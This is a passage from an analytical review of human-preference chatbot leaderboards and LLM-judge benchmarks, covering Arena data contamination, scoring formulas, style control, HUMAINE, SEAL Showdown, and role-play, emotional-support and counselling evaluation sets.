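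A developer that runs its own model on the Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, and those prompts help predict later ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data could improve a model's performance, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an LLM as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on a general knowledge exam did not improve.

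Singh and colleagues report the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena made the fair objection that this was not a gain on the Arena itself, because no person had voted. The experiment still makes it likely that Arena data helps a model with Arena-style questions, though it doesn't show by how many points.

Scores for retired models are also hard to compare with scores for newer ones, because the questions people ask change over time. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would not benefit from this change, because its score dates from when fewer people asked questions in Russian. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of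 task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. LMArena said it would mark retired models clearly, which helps readers but doesn't make the old and new scores comparable.

Private testing and unequal access therefore distort the ranking, but each vote still records what a person preferred. These practices also affect judge tests indirectly, through the mix of models in the public vote data, which leaves out private battles and contains a great many answers from a few large companies.

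### When one score per model is not enough

Bradley–Terry scores predict how two models will do against each other from their results against shared opponents. That prediction can go wrong when the two are very similar. Take an invented case in which a new version of a chatbot writes almost the same answers as the old one but makes fewer slips. Against a rival with a different tone and layout, voters mostly follow their taste, so the new version wins 52% of votes and the old one 48%. The odds of the new version beating the old one should then be

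(52/48) × (52/48) ≈ 1.17

or a win rate of about 54%. But when voters see the two versions side by side, the slips are almost the only difference between them, and the new version might win 60%.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that named a winner. Their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the formula, so that a model with score x beats one with score y with probability

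1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. A value above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. With k at 1.37, for example, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation between the models | k, ties left out | k, ties as half a win | k in newer votes (2025), ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
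| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The effect shrinks by about half or more when ties count as half a win, as they do on the Arena, partly because related models tie more often. Voters called a tie, or called both answers bad, in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and 35% of those between unrelated models. The effect has the same direction in the newer votes, but there are too few of them to establish it for each relation separately.

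Bakshi and colleagues do not know exactly why related models behave like this. The effect was stronger for models with similar wording, as one would expect if voters focus on the few differences. But voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern even if none of them judges this way.

Correcting the error hardly changes the leaderboard's order, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. In the 2024 data, no score moved by more than 8 points and no model by more than three places. The error matters more to a lab testing whether its new version beats the old one, because the scores are least accurate for that comparison. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would estimate the win rate to within three percentage points, whereas votes against other opponents would leave an error of about 2.5 percentage points however many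 the lab collected. Individual votes are unaffected, because the error comes from the formula that combines them.

A more radical solution is to drop the Bradley–Terry curve. Frauen and colleagues first estimate how likely people are to prefer each model to each other model on a given prompt, then choose how to turn those probabilities into scores. One choice is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating each of the others. Another is rank centrality, which is based on a hypothetical rater who keeps switching between models and moves more often to the ones people prefer. A model's score is the share of time this rater spends on it in the long run.

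A machine learning program predicts the probabilities, and it can use an LLM judge's verdicts as input. Because the program makes mistakes, Frauen and colleagues compare its predictions with the recorded human votes and use the differences to correct the scores, giving more weight to votes on pairs that rarely appear. In simulations where the true scores were known, the 95% confidence intervals contained them 85% to 97% of the time with the correction and at most 20% of the time without it.

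On 32,980 Arena conversations with 20 models, all the methods gave rankings close to the published one, though the Bradley–Terry version differed from it somewhat more than the Borda and rank centrality versions did. Nobody knows the true order, so this can't show which method is best. The new method can become unstable when some pairs of models are rarely compared, which is common on the Arena. Huang and colleagues also point out that a developer could raise its model's average win rate by entering many slightly weaker copies of it. This is a serious drawback because private testing is already in dispute.

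### Length and formatting

In 2024, OpenAI's small, inexpensive GPT-4o-mini ranked far higher on the Arena than many people thought it deserved. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, looked at some of the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests.

The Arena's style control addresses the first of these by removing the advantage of length and formatting from the scores. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 55% of the votes only because its answers are longer. An ordinary ranking would put that model about 35 points ahead, while style control would give both models the same score. This works because a model's answers vary in length between questions, so the program can compare the same model's results with longer and shorter answers.

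Controlling for style noticeably changed the order. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang reported in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This suggests that style influenced the original ranking, but it doesn't make the new ranking the correct one, since voting for clear headings isn't a mistake. Style control also doesn't adjust for refusals, which users may reasonably dislike.

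Arena later extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. It acknowledged that the analysis was still observational, since cheerful answers may also be better for other reasons. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same answer in different styles, which ordinary Arena voting cannot do.

Style control adjusts the scores, not the votes. An LLM judge tested on those votes still gains agreement by preferring long, neatly formatted answers wherever the voters did. A judge that ignores formatting may score lower even if it is better at spotting errors. Researchers can check for this by measuring agreement separately on pairs of similar length and layout, where style gives the judge little help.

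## HUMAINE and SEAL Showdown: recruited users in longer conversations

Arena's votes come mostly from short exchanges, and its voters are whoever chooses to visit the site. Two benchmarks launched in September 2025 collect votes differently. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, runs HUMAINE by paying a planned sample of people to hold longer conversations. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs SEAL Showdown, where people vote while using chatbots for their own purposes. Both companies know who their voters are, so they can compare votes across age groups and countries.

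### How HUMAINE collects votes

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They sampled from 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They aimed for about 1,000 people per group, according to *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that announced the benchmark. Someone who belonged to several groups could take part once for each. Participants earned £9 an hour, and a typical session took 15 minutes.

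HUMAINE participants chose their own topics and sent every message to two anonymous models. They could vote only after three turns. The median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 on the early Arena. The topics were less technical than on Arena, where software and IT now account for a third of text votes. An LLM classified 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as information seeking and 2.4% as technical assistance, and the most common subject was health.

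While people chatted, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked their messages for single-word replies, repeated pasting, abrupt changes of topic and attempts to game the system. It sent advice to anyone it flagged, and the researchers removed people who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. The check doesn't cover the votes, so someone who wrote full sentences and then voted at random would pass. It may also make the conversations a little less natural.

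The researchers chose the pairs with a method based on TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games. The method estimates each model's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and favours pairs whose result is hardest to predict. Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, so the closest pairs could differ between groups.

### Five questions and very different tie rates

After the chat, participants voted five times, each time for one model or a tie. Four votes covered task performance and reasoning, communication, how smoothly the model adapted during the conversation, and its trustworthiness, ethics and safety. The fifth was for the overall winner. The four qualities came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 narrower ones. Many of those ratings were so closely correlated that people evidently did not distinguish between the qualities, so the researchers merged them.

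Even the remaining questions overlap. In Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*, a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five answers, which suggests that participants mostly record one general impression. Still, in about 17% of votes that named an overall winner, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one of the four specific qualities.

Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that these conversations gave people too little evidence to judge safety. The second explanation seems likely for a chat about cooking or sport, but the votes are consistent with both.

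Because of these tie rates, an LLM judge's agreement with the users depends heavily on how often it calls a tie. A judge that called every comparison a tie would match 65% of the trust votes, while one that never called a tie could match at most 35%. On the overall winner, the first judge would match 10% of the votes and the second at most 90%.

### Ties, groups and census weights

Petrova and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives ties their own probability. If one model has an advantage of η over another, its chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the proportions

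e^η : ν : e^(−η)

where ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. Take an advantage of 0.2. If ν is 0.22, which gives about 10% ties between equal models, the better model wins 54% of votes, ties 10% and loses 36%. If ν is 3.71, which gives 65% ties between equal models, it wins 21%, ties 65% and loses 14%. Either way, it wins 60% of the votes that name a winner. A question with many ties can therefore still rank the models, but it needs many more votes.

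The advantage also depends on who is voting. Each model has a baseline strength, with a small adjustment up or down for each of the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. If a young Democrat likes a model, the reason could be age or politics. The program can separate the two because it also has votes from young non-Democrats and older Democrats. It pulls the adjustments for each characteristic towards zero unless the votes show a consistent pattern. This technique, called partial pooling, stops a few odd votes in a small group from producing a large adjustment.

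The last step weights the groups by their share of the population. Suppose a model has a bonus of 0.12 among people aged 18 to 34, no adjustment in the middle group, and a penalty of 0.12 among people aged 55 and over. If these groups make up 28%, 34% and 38% of adults, the model's strength changes by

0.28 × 0.12 − 0.38 × 0.12 ≈ −0.01

Weighting corrects the balance between groups, but it assumes that the older people who join Prolific judge chatbots as other older people would. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives some reason to doubt this. It compares survey answers from Prolific and the polling company Ipsos, both weighted to the US census, and reports significant differences on some questions.

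In the resulting ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A version of DeepSeek V3 came second. The next three, Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3, had closely overlapping scores, and many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

### How much of the age difference is chance?

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement between groups by the average distance between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

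Ranks would move somewhat even if every group had identical tastes, because a ranking from fewer votes is less accurate. The paper reports no test of this, but a rough calculation can estimate the size of the effect. Petrova and colleagues report 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. With 2,000 comparisons, each of the 28 models appears about 143 times, so its measured win rate has a typical random error of about four percentage points. If the true win rates were evenly spaced between 30% and 70%, neighbouring models would be only 1.5 points apart, and chance alone would move the average model about two places, or about one and a half places if the range were 20% to 80%.

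The groups may have been smaller than that. The published data contain 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, which makes 23,978 comparisons, or about 1,090 for each of the 22 tournaments. The higher figures apparently count each comparison twice, once for each model. However, the statistical model pools all the votes, so a person recruited as a Democrat also counts towards the estimate for their age group.

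The shifts for ethnicity and politics are therefore no larger than chance could produce if researchers ranked the models separately for each group. Partial pooling removes some of this random variation, so the shifts may still reflect real disagreement, but the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 means little. *HUMAINE*, with slightly fewer votes, reported more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones.

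The age difference is less likely to be chance alone. The 22 groups include only six for age, against eight each for ethnicity and politics, so the average age group should have at least as many votes and its ranks should vary less by chance. Magistral Medium also ranked lower with older participants in both countries. But partial pooling shrinks differences less for a characteristic whose groups appear to differ, which leaves more noise in the estimates, so some of the 2.8 places is probably still chance. Researchers could find out how much by shuffling the age labels among participants and refitting the model.

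Whatever its exact size, the disagreement did not fundamentally change the top of the ranking. People aged 55 and over were also slightly more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to call a tie on the overall winner (12.5% compared with 9.7%).

### Predicting what one person will choose

By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models and had 50,769 votes that named an overall winner. Prolific tried to predict these votes from the conversations but could not get accuracy much above 66%. It used measures of length, structure and hedging, quality scores from an LLM, and an LLM judge that compared the two conversations directly. The judge changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, even when Prolific gave it the person's explanations of earlier votes.

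This is far below GPT-4's 85% on untied MT-Bench votes. Much of MT-Bench was predictable from the question category and the models' names, whereas HUMAINE's adaptive pairing avoids these easy comparisons. Prolific found that its misses were concentrated among pairs that looked similar on everything it could measure.

A better judge might still guess correctly more than 66% of the time. Prolific has not asked the same people to repeat their comparisons, so it does not know how much of the judge's error comes from randomness in people's choices. If people split 66 to 34 on every comparison, no judge could exceed 66%. Prolific sees a sign of such a limit in the 65% from its factor analysis, but this is weak evidence because the 65% is a share of the variation in five answers, while the 66% is a rate of correct guesses that would be 50% by chance.

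Prolific also found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge, such as whether they prefer one model on everything or choose it for one quality. Yet a small difference between groups can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. If 51 models had win rates evenly spaced between 30% and 70%, neighbours would be 0.8 percentage points apart, and a three-point difference in one group would move a model almost four places. Prolific reports country shifts of about this size, with DeepSeek's models ranking three to four places higher in the US and the Claude Opus models doing so in the UK. Its leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers.

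### Choosing a mixture of models

When groups disagree, another option is to recommend a mixture of models instead of a ranking. One way to choose the mixture is a maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory that assigns each model a probability so that no single model beats the mixture on average. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. If three models beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a third.

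Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show that the result can change sharply with the mix of voters. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20% each time. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both rivals overall and gets all the probability in the lottery. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%. A two-point change in English speakers' share of the votes therefore moves about half the probability.

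Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible voter mixes. If the range includes every mix, the robust lottery in this example chooses model 1 with probability two-thirds and model 2 with probability one-third. Its worst win rate is 40%, whereas model 1 alone would win 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, but the lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3 in both groups.

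One study tested robust lotteries on HUMAINE votes for 15 models, grouped by ethnicity and separately by politics, and on Arena votes grouped by language. On held-out votes, the lotteries did better with the least satisfied groups and modestly worse with the most satisfied. The method also resists one way of gaming a leaderboard, because adding weaker copies of a model does not change its rivals' shares.

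Small groups limit the evidence from HUMAINE. The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes for 105 possible pairs of models, or about 13 per pair, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably due to chance. Khalaf and colleagues also did not group the votes by age, although Petrova and colleagues had found the largest differences between age groups. A company that can offer several models could use such a mixture directly, but the mixture is less useful to someone who wants to choose just one model.

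### SEAL Showdown: votes during ordinary use

SEAL Showdown's voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for people who work on AI training data. They get free access to many models through a chat app, which they can use for everyday tasks (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). The app occasionally prompts them to compare two answers, but they can skip the comparison or opt out of voting.

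According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), when a user accepts a comparison, their current model and a randomly selected opponent answer the same message with their names hidden. The user chooses the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer after a tie.

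Each vote therefore compares single replies, but those replies may come well into a real conversation. The current model may have an advantage because the user chose it and it may have written the earlier replies. Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model to remove the average advantage, but the term cannot correct for a model that gains more than others from being the current one.

Of the users, 32.3% are in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Scale AI states that 88.6% have a college degree, but that figure includes people still studying for one. About 60% of users took part in three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 account for 95.3% of the total, so a small group of enthusiasts does not dominate the ranking.

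Scale AI says it will not give outsiders the votes behind the ranking. It may share similar data, but only after at least 60 days. This makes it harder for developers to train on recent prompts, though older ones may still help. Only publicly available models can appear on the public leaderboard, which prevents developers from testing many private versions there and publishing the best score.

### Length, formatting and flattery

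Showdown users strongly favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred more formatting and, surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

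Scale AI therefore adjusts its scores for all three features. This moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text.

In HUMAINE, by contrast, Prolific found that wordier answers were slightly less likely to win, both before and after adjusting for model strength. One possible reason is that the two companies measured length differently. Scale AI counted tokens, which include useful detail, while Prolific relied partly on an LLM's ratings of style, which may pick up padding. The difference could also come from the voters, or from judging whole conversations instead of single replies.

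Prolific found that users slightly preferred flattery. Between two otherwise evenly matched models, an answer one standard deviation more flattering would win about 53% of the time. Without the adjustment for model strength, the figure would be 57%. The adjustment matters because some weak models also flatter more, and a developer that trained on the unadjusted votes would overestimate how much people like flattery.

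### Why GPT-5 ranked low

GPT-5 Chat, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, led the first Showdown ranking. In November 2025, Scale AI added the main GPT-5 model, which reasons before it answers and had ranked highly on tests of ability. At its default setting, it ranked 19th of 22 models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* analyzes this result by looking at reasoning effort, coding and how the company collected votes.

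GPT-5 did not rank higher with more reasoning effort. With the adjustment for style, it ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Without the adjustment, low and medium tied for 18th and high ranked 20th, so the gap between low and medium is less certain.

Coding prompts did not explain the result either, although OpenAI had designed GPT-5 partly for coding. In a comparison of 18 models, GPT-5 at medium effort ranked 16th on coding prompts and 14th on the rest. Showdown ranks a model below only those rivals that are clearly ahead, and fewer rivals are clearly ahead when there are fewer votes. The smaller number of votes on coding prompts should therefore, if anything, have improved GPT-5's coding rank.

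Scale AI then had annotators write prompts to find differences between GPT-5 and its rivals. Excluding ties, GPT-5's win rate ranged from 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% against o4-mini. Each opponent had only 55 to 84 comparisons, too few to tell whether GPT-5 was better or worse than o4-mini, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but it clearly lost to the other nine. Interrupting people's ordinary chats therefore probably did not cause its low rank.

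The result fits Scale AI's earlier comparison of Claude models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare on Showdown to change the ranking much. Prolific likewise reports that reasoning models usually finish in the bottom half of HUMAINE, even though an LLM rates their individual answers highly, because people find them careful and clinical. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It reasons before answering but led HUMAINE's first ranking, so the way a model writes its answer may matter more than whether it reasons first. Scale AI acknowledges that OpenAI optimised GPT-5 for use within other software, such as coding tools and agents, which ordinary chat does not test.

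### Realism, control and representativeness

| | HUMAINE | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Paid participants in the US and UK | Outlier contributors in more than 100 countries |
| Purpose of the chat | A paid study, on the participant's own topic | The user's own tasks |
| What they compare | Two whole conversations | Two replies to one message |
| Questions | Five | One |
| Adjustments | Census weights | Length, formatting and loading time |

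Showdown is more realistic because its users would have had most of these conversations anyway. HUMAINE participants have to find something to talk about for at least three turns, so they may ask questions they do not much care about. But only HUMAINE asks people to judge a whole conversation, so it is more likely to detect a model that gradually loses track of what the user wants.

HUMAINE also has more control over who votes and what they see. Its researchers choose both models, while on Showdown one is always the model the user is already using. But each Showdown vote has the advantage of comparing two replies to the same conversation, so differences in earlier answers cannot directly affect the comparison.

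HUMAINE is clearly more representative of the adult populations of the US and UK. Showdown reaches many more countries and languages, but it does not weight its main ranking to match any population, and people who work on AI training data may notice different things from other users. Gu calls Showdown's rankings representative of a global user base, but the group includes too few older people to support that claim.

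Outside researchers can use either benchmark only to a limited extent to test LLM judges. Prolific has published HUMAINE's votes, with information about the voters, but not the conversations that a judge would need to read. Scale AI keeps the votes used to compute its ranking private.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in the case for recruited voters, though their criticism of self-selected voters may be right. Prolific sells access to more than 200,000 people for testing AI, according to its *Validate your AI models with real-world testing*, and promotes HUMAINE's method as the one it uses for customers' evaluations. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to companies that build and use AI.

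## Preference sets for role-play, emotional support and counselling dialogues

A chatbot that plays a character or comforts someone has to stay consistent over many messages, but few preference sets test this. Most multi-turn pairs share the same conversation and differ only in the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, attribute this to the much greater work of comparing two long conversations that differ in several places than of comparing two replies.

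The remedy was to have an LLM write about 31,000 pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair worse over several turns, and to train a reward model on them. A reward model scores replies so that another model can learn from the scores. When this reward model chose a chatbot's replies, the resulting conversations were rated better than when a reward model without the extra training chose them. But the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the training pairs, so this is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

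### Two replies to the same conversation

Preference pairs that share a conversation history measure only whether a judge can pick the better next message, as did the single-turn tests that ACUTE-Eval was meant to replace. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for role-play. Each item has a character profile, such as Harry Potter's, a conversation so far, and two possible next messages. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language technology compared the messages on abilities such as staying in character and moving the story along. The benchmark includes only pairs in which one message was better in some respect and worse in none. This excludes trade-offs, such as a livelier reply that strays from the character, which are much of what makes role-play hard to judge.

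GPT-4o picked the annotators' choice in 69.1% of pairs, GPT-5 in 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 65.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On the pairs meant to test coherence over several turns, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 66.7%. The published percentages imply that only 63 of the benchmark's roughly 430 pairs were of this kind, so that score has a margin of error of about 12 points. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on rankings made by similar criteria reached 88.3%. The general judges may therefore have done badly partly because they lacked information about these annotators' criteria.

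LLM judges agreed with people more closely in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support. Human raters read a conversation between someone in distress and a supporter, then chose between two final supporter messages, written by people or by LLMs. The LLM judges used a detailed list of criteria that the raters did not have. Across 1,125 comparisons, LLM judges from three companies agreed with the raters 78.7% of the time on average, and the raters agreed with each other 79.5% of the time.

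As on MT-Bench, the judges may still have had room to improve despite this near-match. The three judges agreed with one another more often (85.9%) than with people, so they probably shared some preferences that people did not. When they disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic messages. Agreement fell to 61.3% where the human raters had no clear favourite and the judges' ratings were mixed.

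Two smaller checks show how much such figures depend on how researchers make the labels. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge matched the majority of three annotators on 81.3% of 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue, with a kappa of 0.64. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 48%, well above the one-third expected if raters had used the three labels equally often. *MindTailor* had experts score and rank supportive responses, then converted their answers into pairwise labels in two ways. Agreement ranged from 49% to 69% with ties and from 58% to 77% without them, depending on the judge and the conversion.

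### A judge that can abstain

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, present PANEL, a set of 1,800 pairs that also differ only in the next reply. They took 100 conversations each from ESConv (emotional support), MSC (social chat that continues over several sessions) and DREAM (short dialogues from English exams). Four small open models each wrote a reply to every conversation, which gave six pairs per conversation.

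Three members of the research team compared every pair on relevance, specificity, consistency, empathy and overall quality. The label is the overall verdict alone, which could be a tie. When the annotators disagreed, they discussed the pair until they reached a consensus. The label doesn't show how contested a pair was, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed before discussion, so PANEL has no human agreement rate to compare models against.

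The four models that wrote the replies also served as judges. Gemma 3 12B was the best writer and the most accurate judge. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo came next as judges, and Llama 3.1 8B came last despite being the second-best writer. Excluding ties, the best single judge matched the human label on 87.3% of ESConv pairs, 72.0% of DREAM pairs and 65.4% of MSC pairs. Agreement was probably higher on ESConv because the four models differed clearly in quality there and were close together on MSC, not because emotional support is easier to judge.

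Cheng and colleagues wanted a judge that gives no verdict when it is unsure. They measured the probability p that the judge assigns to answering "A" rather than "B", and set a threshold λ. The judge chooses A if p is above 0.5 + λ and B if p is below 0.5 − λ. Otherwise, a person judges the pair. If λ is 0.2, for example, the judge gives a verdict only when p is above 0.7 or below 0.3.

A method called conformal risk control sets the threshold. The researchers try the judge on n pairs with human labels and count its wrong verdicts, k, at each possible threshold. An abstention never counts as wrong. They then pick the smallest λ for which

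(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10

With 300 labelled pairs, this allows at most 29 wrong verdicts. The added 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the judge gets the next pair wrong. If new pairs come from the same mix of models and conversations, the judge will on average misjudge no more than 10% of them. The guarantee no longer applies if a fifth model or a new kind of conversation is added.

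The 10% is a share of all pairs, including those on which the judge abstained. Dividing the wrong verdicts by the share of pairs that received a verdict shows how often the judge was right when it did commit itself:

| Dataset | Accuracy if it judges every pair | Pairs given a verdict | Wrong verdicts, as a share of all pairs | Accuracy of the verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 87.3% | 81.5% | 9.4% | about 88% |
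| DREAM | 72.0% | 46.3% | 9.3% | about 80% |
| MSC | 65.4% | 34.6% | 10.3% | about 70% |

On MSC, the judge declined to judge almost two-thirds of the pairs, and about 30% of its verdicts on the rest were still wrong, compared with 35% if it had judged every pair. Its confidence was evidently a poor guide to whether it was right. The 10% limit therefore does not mean that nine in ten verdicts are correct.

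Asking the same judge three times, with different prompts and random seeds, and taking a majority vote worked better. On MSC, this gave a verdict on 49.5% of pairs, and about 80% of those verdicts were right. Using three different models gave a verdict on 46.2%, even when each model had its own threshold. Voting probably helps by averaging out the effects of prompt wording and chance. Cheng and colleagues see its benefit as a sign that each model has its own biases, but copies of one model share those biases.

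### Counselling replies with a winner chosen in advance

For *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 118 six-session cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on a client's thoughts and habits. Some cases are real or come from textbooks, and others come from a synthetic dataset. The researchers did not ask people to choose the preferred responses.

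Each of the 6,948 pairs contains the counsellor's reply from the original case, which is the preferred response, and a rejected reply written by an LLM. Zhou and colleagues told the LLM to commit one of 21 faults that therapy clients complain about, such as judging the client or not listening. The fault had to be subtle enough that only an expert would notice.

To check these labels, three licensed CBT practitioners each judged the same 200 pairs, with no ties allowed. They chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs. Their majority choice matched the label in 96% of pairs, and all three made the same choice in 84%. Apart from rounding, these percentages imply that all three chose the counsellor's reply in 160 pairs, two of the three did in 32, and all three preferred the supposedly flawed reply in the remaining eight. The labels are therefore mostly sound, but a judge that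 agreed with the practitioners on those eight pairs would be marked wrong.

A PRMB label measures whether a judge can detect a planted fault, not which of two sincere replies would help a client more, which is the choice a developer usually faces. In the synthetic cases, the winning reply also does not come from a human counsellor. The winner always comes from the source case and the loser from one of ten LLMs, so a judge could score well by recognising the source's style without detecting the fault. A judge that favours LLM prose would score badly for a reason unrelated to therapy.

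The best reward model chose the counsellor's reply in 86.5% of pairs. Among general LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini did so in 83.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 78.0%. Giving GPT-4o-mini relevant CBT material raised its accuracy to 85.8%, while asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 82.8%.

In a harder version, the judge had to rank the counsellor's reply above four flawed ones, and GPT-4o-mini did so in only 62.7% of cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges have difficulty staying consistent when there are several distractors. But a lower score is expected when the judge has to get four comparisons right instead of one. GPT-4o-mini was 83.7% accurate on single comparisons, so if its errors were independent, it would have succeeded only 49% of the time, well below its actual score.

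PRMB covers long courses of therapy, but the judge gets only a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest few messages. This may be why later sessions were not consistently harder. The best reward model's average over the two versions of the test rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones.

### A preference at every turn

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) tracked preferences through a single long conversation, a negotiation training exercise in which a virtual character speaks 23 times after its greeting. For each turn, participants saw one line by a human author and one from a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on similar exercises, and chose the line that fitted the conversation better. To avoid fatigue, each of the 38 participants judged only about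 half the turns, so each turn had about 19 votes.

On 20 of the 23 turns, most participants preferred the human-written line. Support for the model's line ranged from 5% (one person) at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19. It fell slightly over the conversation, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.504).

The same people also rated every line afterwards, and these ratings did diverge. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the model's lines lost 0.029 points per turn relative to the human ones, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last. The ratings may reflect a gradual decline that the votes did not, because a vote does not record how much better one line is. But there was only one scenario, so each turn was a single pair of lines, and the later lines may have been harder for the model to write regardless of the conversation's length. The users' side also followed a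 fixed script, so a poor line from the model could not change what the users said next.

Lu and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each pair 50 times, with the order randomised, and compared its share of votes for the model's line with the human share. The correlation across turns was 0.656, so Gemini's votes were a fair guide to which turns the model handled well, but they accounted for only about 43% of the variation in people's votes. The correlation also doesn't show how often Gemini and people agreed, since it would be just as high if Gemini had favoured the human-written line by 20 points more than people did on every turn.

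Gemini did worse when it rated lines one at a time. Its overall quality scores correlated with human scores at 0.632 for the human-written lines, but not at all for the model's lines. Showing it six rated examples largely fixed this, although the examples came from the same conversation. When Gemini judged three further scenarios, it again preferred the human-written lines, with no significant trend over the turns.

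### Judging whole conversations

*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which model judges compare complete everyday dialogues of two to ten turns. The test has 300 pairs, labelled using scores from five language technology researchers. GPT-4o matched the label on 64.9% of pairs, or 78.2% with ties excluded. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four large judges, matched it on 68.0%, or 80.7% with ties excluded.

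One of their examples shows a problem with giving both assistants the same messages. The user asks for the time. Assistant A replies that it is 2:50 a.m., and assistant B says it cannot provide real-time information. The user then tells both, "Ah, it's so late!", which makes sense only after A's answer. The researchers preferred A, while GPT-4o rated the dialogues equal. The researchers' preference may partly reflect how well A fits user messages that seem to have been written to follow its replies.

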